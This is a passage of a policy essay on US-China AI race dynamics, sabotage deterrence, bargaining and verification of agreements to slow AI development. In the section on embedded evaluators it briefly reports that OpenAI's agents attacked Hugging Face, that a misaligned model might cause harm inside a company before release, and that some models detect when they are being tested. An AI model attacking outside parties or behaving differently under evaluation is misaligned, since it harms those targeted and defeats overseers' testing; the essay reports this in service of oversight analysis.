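Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down its power grid.

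That comparison is limited because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that a state could approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack. AI had, by Amodei's account, been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, but it would be hard to name the day when this became a recursion.

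MIRI also sees a circular argument in the proposal. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can't convincingly threaten to punish something that it needs inspections to detect. A state could avoid this problem by basing its threats on things that are already visible, such as chip factories or very large data centres. MIRI favours earlier red lines of this kind and accepts that they would delay some of AI's benefits.

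### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to one made before the sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and that both continue to advance, but more slowly. If an attack in the example had only a 10% chance of preventing dominance, it would never be worthwhile, even if d were 100%.

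Sabotage also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Adding a 5% chance of a nuclear war, counted as a loss of 1,000, would raise K in the example from 14 to 64, which is more than an attack could gain. A Chinese leader might then prefer to risk American domination. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that governments regard training a model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

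Even a believable threat of sabotage might not persuade a state to stop its AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state which halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. This holds only if the attack is limited to the project. Threatening wider punishment would give the state more reason to stop, but it would also make war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage threats could still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research.

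If states protect their projects from quiet sabotage, their rivals may be left able to threaten only missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore discourage states from hardening their projects too much. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, take nearly the opposite view and would make the American AI industry more resilient to deter attacks on it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint, to threats of preventive war.

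In the example, if resilience halved an attack's chance of success to 25%, the threshold for attacking would rise from 28% to 56%. This would make a false alarm less likely to start a war, but also make a real bid for dominance more likely to succeed. Someone who doubts that a lead in AI can be decisive should prefer resilience, because most of the danger would then come from false alarms.

The critics make a good case that MAIM would be much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. But Hendrycks and Khoja are right that their proposal doesn't create the temptation to sabotage a rival. Governments will feel that temptation if they believe superintelligence would be decisive.

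### How racing can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to build superintelligence because doing so could provoke an attack. Advocates of an American project assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival, in particular because it might destroy their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They might choose a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, despite some risk of escalation, over permanent subjection.

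Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep its project secret, which they think is unlikely to work. Or its rivals might expect to win, but this requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

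They conclude that the race is a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs, read with the column player's number first to match their description, give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do the same, so verification could be far from perfect. The threshold depends on the chosen payoffs, and would rise to 58% if holding back alone were worth −10 because it meant subjection.

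The argument is effective against people who think superintelligence would be decisive and the United States should race for it. It is weaker against people who want a lead for ordinary economic or military reasons, since a modest advantage gives rivals little reason to risk a war. Nuclear deterrence may also weaken the argument, because a government would attack American data centres only if it believed both that it would otherwise lose everything and that the United States would respond with restraint.

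### Hiding a project and hiding its progress

The United States kept the Manhattan Project so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president, yet Soviet spies were already reporting on it. An AI project on a similar scale would be even harder to hide. Katzke and Futerman list energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers among the signs that would reveal it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because developers might spread the work across many sites or learn to build underground.

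For now, a rival can probably see that a large project exists, but what the project has achieved is much harder to see, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was attempting famous unsolved problems four days after its training began, and no satellite could have shown that. Katzke and Futerman may therefore be too confident that China would realise when the United States was close to superintelligence. China would see the buildings but have to guess what had been achieved inside them, and a nervous government might overestimate it.

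Spies can fill this gap, but the effect depends on whether they only observe or also steal. A spy who reads a laboratory's internal results may prevent a false alarm, while one who copies the trained model lets his country catch up. In the attack example, if theft cut the rival's estimate of d from 40% to 20%, attacking would no longer be worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. If rivals' espionage succeeds, they keep pace and the leader gains little from racing, but if it fails, they may attack. The most dangerous case may be partial success, where spies can see that the leader is about to win but can't copy its model.

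Poor security is still a bad way to keep the peace. A thief may not copy the leader's precautions along with its AI model, and in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower lead means less safety. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that little separates spying to monitor a rival from stealing secrets to overtake it. A government that finds an intruder in its best laboratory may respond before it knows whether the intruder was there to monitor, steal or prepare sabotage. Agreed inspections might avoid some of this suspicion, though they can also expose secrets.

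The United States and China probably don't see each other's progress equally well. According to the same commentary, security at American laboratories is "shockingly lax", while Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to a state with few limits on domestic surveillance. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but this shows only what they have chosen to release. Beijing could therefore have a fairly accurate picture of American progress while Washington overestimates China's, as it once overestimated Soviet missile production.

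## What an agreement must offer each side

A government will keep an agreement to slow down only while it expects to do better under it than by racing. It has to expect this when it signs and for as long as it could still cheat. Leading and trailing governments will often disagree about what would make the agreement worth keeping.

### Signing a deal and keeping it

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan puts invented numbers on both decisions. A country gets 1 for surviving and up to 4 more for controlling the most advanced AI. Two equal rivals share that control evenly if both race or both pause, while a country that advances alone takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. These are the payoffs, with the leader's first:

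| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring helps if a country that discovers its rival's secret advance would start racing again. A country that cheats then gets a payoff of 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement. Cheating is no longer the better choice once the rival has a 32% chance of finding out in time. That is enough to deter a government that compares expected payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would get away with it 68% of the time.

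Each country also has to pay for monitoring, which at first costs it 0.86 of the 1.5 it gains when both pause instead of racing. As chip stocks grow, a country that cheated could catch up sooner, so monitors have to work faster and the cost rises. After 18.9 months it passes 1.5, and both countries would rather race than pay. The agreement could last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but neither country would sign if it cost twice as much.

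The threat to restart can fail if racing is too dangerous. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a joint race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and no amount of monitoring deters a rival that knows this. About six months of safety research would make a race safe enough for the threat to work, and the agreement could then last until month 10.4. When Gan lowers the danger of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, the threat works from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the countries would pay for monitoring for only a few days.

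A leader doesn't need an agreement for a short pause. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the risk from 80% to 29% if the leader pauses alone, and to 27% if both sides pause. But the leader can't pause alone for longer without letting the follower overtake. A two-year joint pause would lower the risk to 7%, and a three-year one to 2.3%. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely finished. If the follower's own development stays dangerous after that, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79%.

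The follower's caution therefore matters. An agreement could require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, which Gan estimates would cut the remaining risk of a three-year pause by about a third. If the 10% risk in the game fell by the same proportion, the agreement could last 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

### Why a freeze is hard to sell

The analysis so far assumes that the agreement gives the follower an equal share of control. A freeze that preserved the leader's advantage would give the follower less. If the agreement left the leader certain of control, the follower's payoff from a joint pause would be 0.7 under Gan's formulas, below the 1.0 it expects from racing, so it would refuse.

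The share of control the follower needs to sign an agreement depends on the price of monitoring. New calculations from the same formulas show that it would sign for any share above 8% if monitoring were free, but would need 43% at Gan's price and 35% at half that price. A smaller share makes cheating more tempting, so the agreement takes more monitoring to enforce, and the follower gains less in return for paying for it. Cheaper monitoring would therefore let a leader keep more of its lead.

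A follower with poor prospects in an open race isn't easier to satisfy. If the leader would get 60% of the control in a race and the agreement preserved that share, the follower would gain less by complying and more by cheating, and the agreement would last only 2.9 months.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the premise that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An opinion column in Townhall, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), gives an idea of how such offers sound in Beijing. When the columnist remarked to a counterpart there that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

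Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries negotiate when to slow down rather than how fast to develop AI. They would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or trying harder to manipulate its evaluations, and slow specified work when those signs appeared. The rule would probably apply to an American laboratory first, while Chinese laboratories could continue until they reached the same point. Beijing should therefore like it better than a freeze, though Washington may like it less.

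### Sharing technology with the laggard

A leader can share other benefits with the laggard without giving up its lead. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power. In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse a similar bargain for dangerous technologies, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

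An invented example shows why the gap between them matters. Winning the race is worth 100. If the laggard races, it wins with probability p, gains 5 from what it learns along the way, and causes accidents that reduce the leader's payoff by 5. Under the bargain, the leader is certain to win, but it shares technology worth 30 to the laggard and loses advantage worth 15 by doing so.

The laggard prefers the bargain if 100p + 5 is less than 30, so p must be below 25%. If it is closer behind than that, it would rather try to win. The leader prefers the bargain if 100p + 5 is more than 15, so p must be above 10%. Otherwise it would rather keep its technology than share it to stop a rival that will probably never catch up. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Fear of accidents can widen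 this range. If the laggard's accidents would lower the leader's payoff by more than 15, the leader in the example would share its technology no matter how far ahead it was.

Money is less reliable than shared technology. If the leader promised the laggard regular payments to stop racing, it would pull further ahead while the laggard sat out. Once the laggard's chance of winning had dropped to, say, 3%, the leader would have little reason to go on paying. A laggard that foresaw this would never stop. If the leader paid everything in advance, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader still has a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

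The bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring. Suppose the laggard has a 20% chance of winning an open race but, under the bargain, could cheat only enough to have a 2% chance. The leader would lose 17 under the bargain and 25 in the race, so it would tolerate the cheating.

AI makes the bargain harder because its uses are difficult to separate. A model that designs medicines may also speed up AI research, whereas a nuclear power reactor is not itself a bomb. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that even the nuclear regime has critics who think it has done more harm than good.

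The leader could give the laggard online access to its models without handing them over. But it could cut off that access at any time, leaving the laggard no better prepared to resume the race. Advanced chips, which China can't freely buy now, would preserve the laggard's threat to resume the race. But they would also make cheating easier. Gan considers a laggard that makes 59% of its initial progress through its own research instead of 19%, as one with more chips might. It catches up with a paused leader in 7.6 months instead of 12, and the agreement lasts 2.5 months instead of 18.9.

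### Promising not to abuse a lead

A laggard might accept second place if it believed the winner would leave it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, examines how a state approaching a decisive strategic advantage could convince its rivals that it would do so. In the paper's game, the leader is either restrained, with nothing to gain from dominating its rival, or aggressive, and the rival must decide whether to attack without knowing which type of leader it faces.

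Suppose domination would gain an aggressive leader 50 and cost the rival 100, while a war now would cost each side 20. The rival attacks if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of signal:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it dominates its rival | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
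| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI follow published rules | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that research | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for restraint | Chips in another country's custody | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

Sunk costs don't separate sincere leaders from insincere ones, because an aggressive leader has more to gain by avoiding a war. A restrained leader would accept a loss of up to 20 to send a signal that prevented an attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, since it would also keep its chance of domination. Any loss large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalments fail for much the same reason.

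A penalty or a refundable deposit changes what the leader wants to do later. If it is at least 50, even an aggressive leader gains nothing by dominating its rival. The rival then no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces, though it still can't tell, because both kinds will send the signal.

These signals can also separate aggressive leaders from restrained ones in the unusual case where an aggressive leader thinks leaving its advantage unused is worse than war, perhaps because its rival might catch up. If leaving it unused meant a loss of 30, a penalty above 70 would make the aggressive leader refuse to send the signal. A restrained leader could then prove its intentions without losing anything by sending it, but an aggressive leader would reveal itself by refusing and end up at war.

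Making the penalty large enough would be very hard in practice. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with a decisive advantage might not care what other governments thought. A deposit that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. One of their more promising ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word, unless American forces reached them first.

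They also discuss weapons that physically can't strike first, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after a first strike. The United States is very unlikely to accept such measures soon. It could more easily write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI models follow, or give Congress more say over first strikes and covert action. Even these steps might alarm a rival by suggesting that new weapons were on the way.

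Governments also change, and in the example a rival would attack despite the signal if it thought a restrained leader was more than 20% likely to turn aggressive. Patell and Guest apply this result to penalties that already restrain both kinds of leader, where a change in intentions shouldn't matter. The problem is real when a signal reveals only present intentions, or when the gain from domination might come to exceed the penalty.

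Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent an attack. A rival might think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 70% chance that the United States would abuse it. The combined chance is 21%, just above the threshold for attacking. If American signals reduced the last figure to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 18% and the rival would not attack. Such signals could also help a pacing agreement, because a laggard that fears defeat less needs less trust in its rival before it stops.

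### Trade threats and chip controls

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to push China towards a mutual deal with "the threat of throttling". Such a threat works by making racing less attractive. In Gan's game, a penalty of 0.3 on open racing would be just enough for a follower to accept a complete freeze, if monitoring were free. With the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the penalty would have to be about 2.2, more than twice the payoff the follower expects from a race. If the deal gave the follower a quarter of the control, a penalty of about 1.0 would be enough. Threats can therefore replace some concessions, but the penalty must be very large if the deal is very unequal.

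Beijing would also have to believe that Washington would carry out its threats, but restricting trade would hurt the United States too. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul (2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China has become less dependent on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. Each government might expect the other to give in first.

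China faces chip controls whether or not it slows its AI development, so the controls give it no reason to slow down. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* recalls that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. China could easily see a request to slow down as another way to maintain that lead. *Back to the Future*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, concludes that the Biden-era controls greatly accelerated China's drive for technological self-reliance. The more self-reliant China becomes, the less Washington can offer by relaxing the controls or threaten by tightening them.

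It may also be worth keeping some controls during an agreement, because they give the leader more time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises that to 13.3 months, while halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's methods raises it to 14.9. Better security at American laboratories might therefore add more time than tighter chip controls, and Beijing would have a harder time calling it hostile.

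### Commitments made by the end of November 2026

American and Chinese leaders have agreed on little that would slow AI development. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from a modest agreement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi said that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon.

On 25 September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes a smaller result, in which the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed there were "no specific new AI developments".

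Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise might make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't limit what either country develops. Trump also opposed global regulation of AI at the time, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

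Companies have made more detailed promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to have internal safety controls, a team that makes sure they work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

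In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan makes the generous assumption that audits would lead every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%. The laboratories would then also race faster, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. With a common limit on capability research as well, the risk would fall to 4%.

### Incumbents and enforcement

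A common limit on the pace of AI development would preserve the companies' existing ranking, and many people suspect that it would mainly protect those already in front. Wagman thinks it is fair to ask whether the leading companies' concern for safety also serves their competitive interests, although she found the suspicion much harder to sustain after the events of September.

Gan's results give the critics some support, because in his model newcomers make the race more dangerous. When two laboratories compete, they put 11% of their computing power into capability research. With three the share rises to 50%, and with four it reaches 95%, the most the model allows. A regulator who cared only about safety might therefore want to keep newcomers out.

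One remedy in the same model protects nobody's lead. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, laboratories publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. A rule based on capability would be a more practical compromise, because newcomers could advance as fast as they liked until they reached the limit.

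Competition law is another obstacle to agreements between companies. Gan suggests treating rules on research speed and safety differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Another objection is that no international deal would hold. *Who Can Say No?* quotes Amodei's view that the more ambitious forms of global agreement are "unlikely", and answers that the Cold War superpowers opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, likewise argued before the September talks that a deal would need mutual self-interest rather than trust.

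The precedent is encouraging but unusual. Coe and Vaynman, whom *Gan* cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. Even with good monitoring, both sides racing is still an equilibrium in Gan's game, so a well-designed agreement could fail if each government expected the other to race. Governments could sign for a year at a time and renew only while monitoring kept up, but both might then spend the last months of each term preparing to race.

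The United States could also begin pacing without China. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect American pacing to let China win the race misjudge China's capabilities. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that pacing at home would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

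In Gan's two-country scenario, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to below 1% and still finish first. The risk of catastrophe would fall only from 80% to 72%, because the follower would keep racing while the leader took longer to finish. If the leader instead put 5% into capability research and 25% into safety, the risk would fall to 41%. That is a large reduction for one country acting alone, but a three-year joint pause might reduce the risk much further, to 2.3%.

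## How compliance could be checked and safety information shared

A government that has promised to slow its AI development will compare what it could gain by cheating with what it would lose if its rival caught it. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Wagman, who worked for years on international rules against money laundering, thinks perfect verification is impossible. Under the lower standard Wagman sets, cheating has to be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

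### Detection in time

Let G be what a country gains by cheating successfully instead of keeping its word. Let F be the difference to the cheat between getting away with it and getting caught in time. If the chance of timely detection is p, cheating doesn't pay when

p × F > G.

The 32% threshold in Gan's game comes from this rule, with G at 0.7 and F at 2.2.

The speed of a monitoring system matters as much as its thoroughness. Suppose G is 10 and F is 40, which puts the threshold at 25%, and a secret programme needs four months to build a lead that the rival can't undo. One monitoring system is certain to uncover the programme, but only after eight months. A second has a 10% chance of uncovering it in any given month, and would still miss 28% of such programmes after a year. The first system has a p of zero and deters nobody, because it finds the programme too late. The second has a 34%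 chance of finding the programme within four months, which is above the threshold.

Any dispute over the evidence also uses up part of those four months. If the two governments take two months to settle what a suspicious electricity bill means, p falls to 19% and the patchy system no longer deters cheating. The same happens if growing chip stocks let a cheat finish in two months instead of four. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds an equivalent result for firms, whose pacing breaks down once a secret sprint can last too long.

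False alarms limit how automatic the penalty can be. If a system wrongly raises an alarm in 2% of months, there is a 52% chance of at least one false alarm during a three-year agreement. If every alarm restarted the race, the agreement would probably collapse because of a false alarm. It therefore needs a step between the alarm and the penalty, such as a right to an urgent inspection, but states have historically refused to cooperate on inspections.

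### Why inspections threaten the inspected

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control is rare because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. An agreement has to be transparent enough to expose cheating but secure enough that the openness doesn't shift the balance of power, and sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions. The paper points out that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, can't be sufficient, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

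A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A state can run a secret weapons programme that costs it 1 per round and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 60 more to it than getting caught, so each round of cheating tempts it with 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5. The agreement gives it benefits worth 12. It loses these if monitors detect the programme, or if the programme succeeds and everybody sees the new weapon. If monitors detect an unfinished programme with probability τ, the expected loss is

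12 × (0.1 + 0.9τ),

which is at least 5 only if τ is about 35% or more.

The monitoring state gains 8 from the agreement. If each percentage point of detection also gives it information worth 0.2 in a war or an arms race, it would do better to break the agreement and use that information once τ exceeds 40%. An agreement is therefore possible if τ is between 35% and 40%. If each percentage point is worth 0.3, the ceiling falls to 27%, which is below the 35% minimum, so no agreement is possible however the two states divide the benefits.

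Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three arms races that account for almost 40% of all the arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use them to try to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany was complying. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements were limited to weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where inspections would reveal little beyond compliance.

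Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring costs nothing to run, because they regard inspectors' budgets as negligible next to the cost of arming. In Gan's model, the burden of monitoring eventually ends the agreement. The two views are compatible if most of that burden is lost secrecy rather than spending on salaries and equipment.

### What an inspector could learn from an AI project

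A trained AI model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. But inspectors seldom need a copy, because they can test the model on its owner's computers.

Algorithms are a harder case because a good training method may take only a few pages to describe, and an inspector who has understood it can't forget it. Unlike counting a rival's missiles, learning how a rival trains its models helps the inspector's country train its own. In Gan's main example, the follower makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, so an inspection that leaked them would also shorten the time the leader has to respond to cheating.

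Data centres are nearly the reverse. They are hard to hide and inspectors could steal little by looking at them, but a plan of the power supply and cooling would help a saboteur. This makes it harder to combine inspections with the threat of sabotage, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, because a country would be especially reluctant to admit inspectors from a rival that has threatened to disable its data centres.

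Commercial use also complicates inspection. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states don't want arms control to limit the valuable civilian ones. In a large data centre, civilian and military work may run on the same chips in the same week. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run could therefore come across the work of banks, hospitals and drug companies that are not parties to the agreement.

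### Ways of checking

The main proposals differ in how much they reveal, both about compliance and about everything else.

| Method | Shows | Misses | Exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | How much computing each side could do | What the chips are doing, and better algorithms | Size and location of chip stocks | Feasible soon for new chips, slower for old ones |
| Outside observation of data centres | Where large sites are and how fast they grow | What runs inside | Little that rivals can't already see | Available now |
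| Checks on computing workloads | Whether a computation matches its owner's declaration | Computing that the system doesn't cover | Training methods, unless the check reveals only its result | Mostly research |
| Inspectors | Whether sites, equipment and records match declarations | What happens between visits | Layouts, methods and customers' business | Long practice with weapons, very little with AI |
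| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and real intentions | What staff don't know or dare not report | Whatever the employee chooses to tell | Some protection in America, none between rivals |
| Evaluators embedded in laboratories | Unreleased models, safety procedures, internal decisions | Laboratories that don't admit them | Most of a company's secrets, to a few outsiders | Began in October 2026 |

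josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, separates the methods a country can use alone from those that need the rival's help. By Coe and Vaynman's account, this is also roughly the line between the arms agreements that states made and those they didn't. Satellite images and estimates of chip production fall on the easy side of it. For AI they are less informative than they were for warships, because a battleship that exists is a battleship, while a data centre that exists may be doing almost anything.

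Chip accounting is promising because few factories can make the most advanced chips. A register could list each chip with its owner and location, and inspectors could check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips are missing from their listed locations, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the register lists ten thousand chips or ten million. A complete register would set an upper limit on each side's computing power, but what each side could build with that power would still grow as algorithms improved, which is how DeepSeek surprised American officials in 2025.

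Workload checks are meant to fill that gap. In one design, a developer stores a digital fingerprint of its model at regular points during training. An inspector later picks one stretch of the training at random, and computers repeat it from the stored records. If the new fingerprint matches the old one, the developer's account of that stretch is true. If both sides trust the equipment used for the repetition, the inspector needs to learn only whether the fingerprints match. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security more than any other method in the table, because the inspector could check compliance without learning anything else about the site. The United States and China don't yet have equipment that they both trust, and each would suspect a device the other had built.

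Whistleblowers cost little and can reveal things sensors cannot, such as a plan to resume development next spring. But they would expose American breaches more often than Chinese ones. Coxon could resign from Anthropic and criticise it in public, while a Chinese engineer who disclosed a state project would presumably risk far more. Washington is therefore unlikely to accept an agreement that relies heavily on whistleblowers.

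Several weak detection methods can together be as effective as a strong one. Three independent checks that each have a 15% chance of timely detection have a 39% chance between them, well above the 25% threshold in the earlier example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, applies this idea through six largely independent layers of verification, some based on chips and the devices attached to them and some on people. The report acknowledges that part of the technology still has to be built and tested. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also think that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who drafted a treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, rely mainly on tracking chips and limiting the size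 of training runs. All three groups are more optimistic about verification after a period of preparation than about verifying an agreement signed tomorrow.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper, has both Chinese and Western authors, which matters because the US and Chinese governments distrust each other's tools. They divide the methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and say that these vary in maturity. Before choosing among them, governments have to turn their goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, an inspector might confirm that no training run used more than a stated amount of computing power, but could not confirm that a country is "developing AI responsibly".

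### Evaluators inside the laboratories

So far, companies have made more progress than governments. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July.

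The company says it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This is a version of Coe and Vaynman's problem. The public therefore gets conclusions from evaluators who have seen the evidence.

The older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage inside the company before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. Some models can also tell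 when they are being tested. Apollo has an interest here, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but July's events support the argument.

Access alone won't be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo proposes that developers make explicit safety claims, that evaluators try to verify or falsify them, and that the results be public. An evaluator who has access but no specific claim to check can report only a general impression, which is also why Shih and colleagues give governments similar advice.

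On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

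Because METR works with both companies, it could in principle reassure each that the other is keeping a promise, without revealing either one's methods. That would help with pacing among American laboratories but much less between countries. Wagman objects that evaluators inside companies solve the problem within the laboratory but not the one between strategic rivals. Beijing has little reason to believe an American nonprofit about American laboratories, and Chinese laboratories have not admitted any comparable evaluators. The obvious remedy would be mixed teams, with Chinese evaluators in San Francisco and American ones in Hangzhou, but each government would probably regard the other's evaluators as spies, in some cases perhaps correctly.

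### The dispute over perplexity

Even an evaluator with full access needs something to measure. A fixed limit on computing power restricts AI capabilities less as algorithms improve. The abilities that matter most for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure with tests, according to METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

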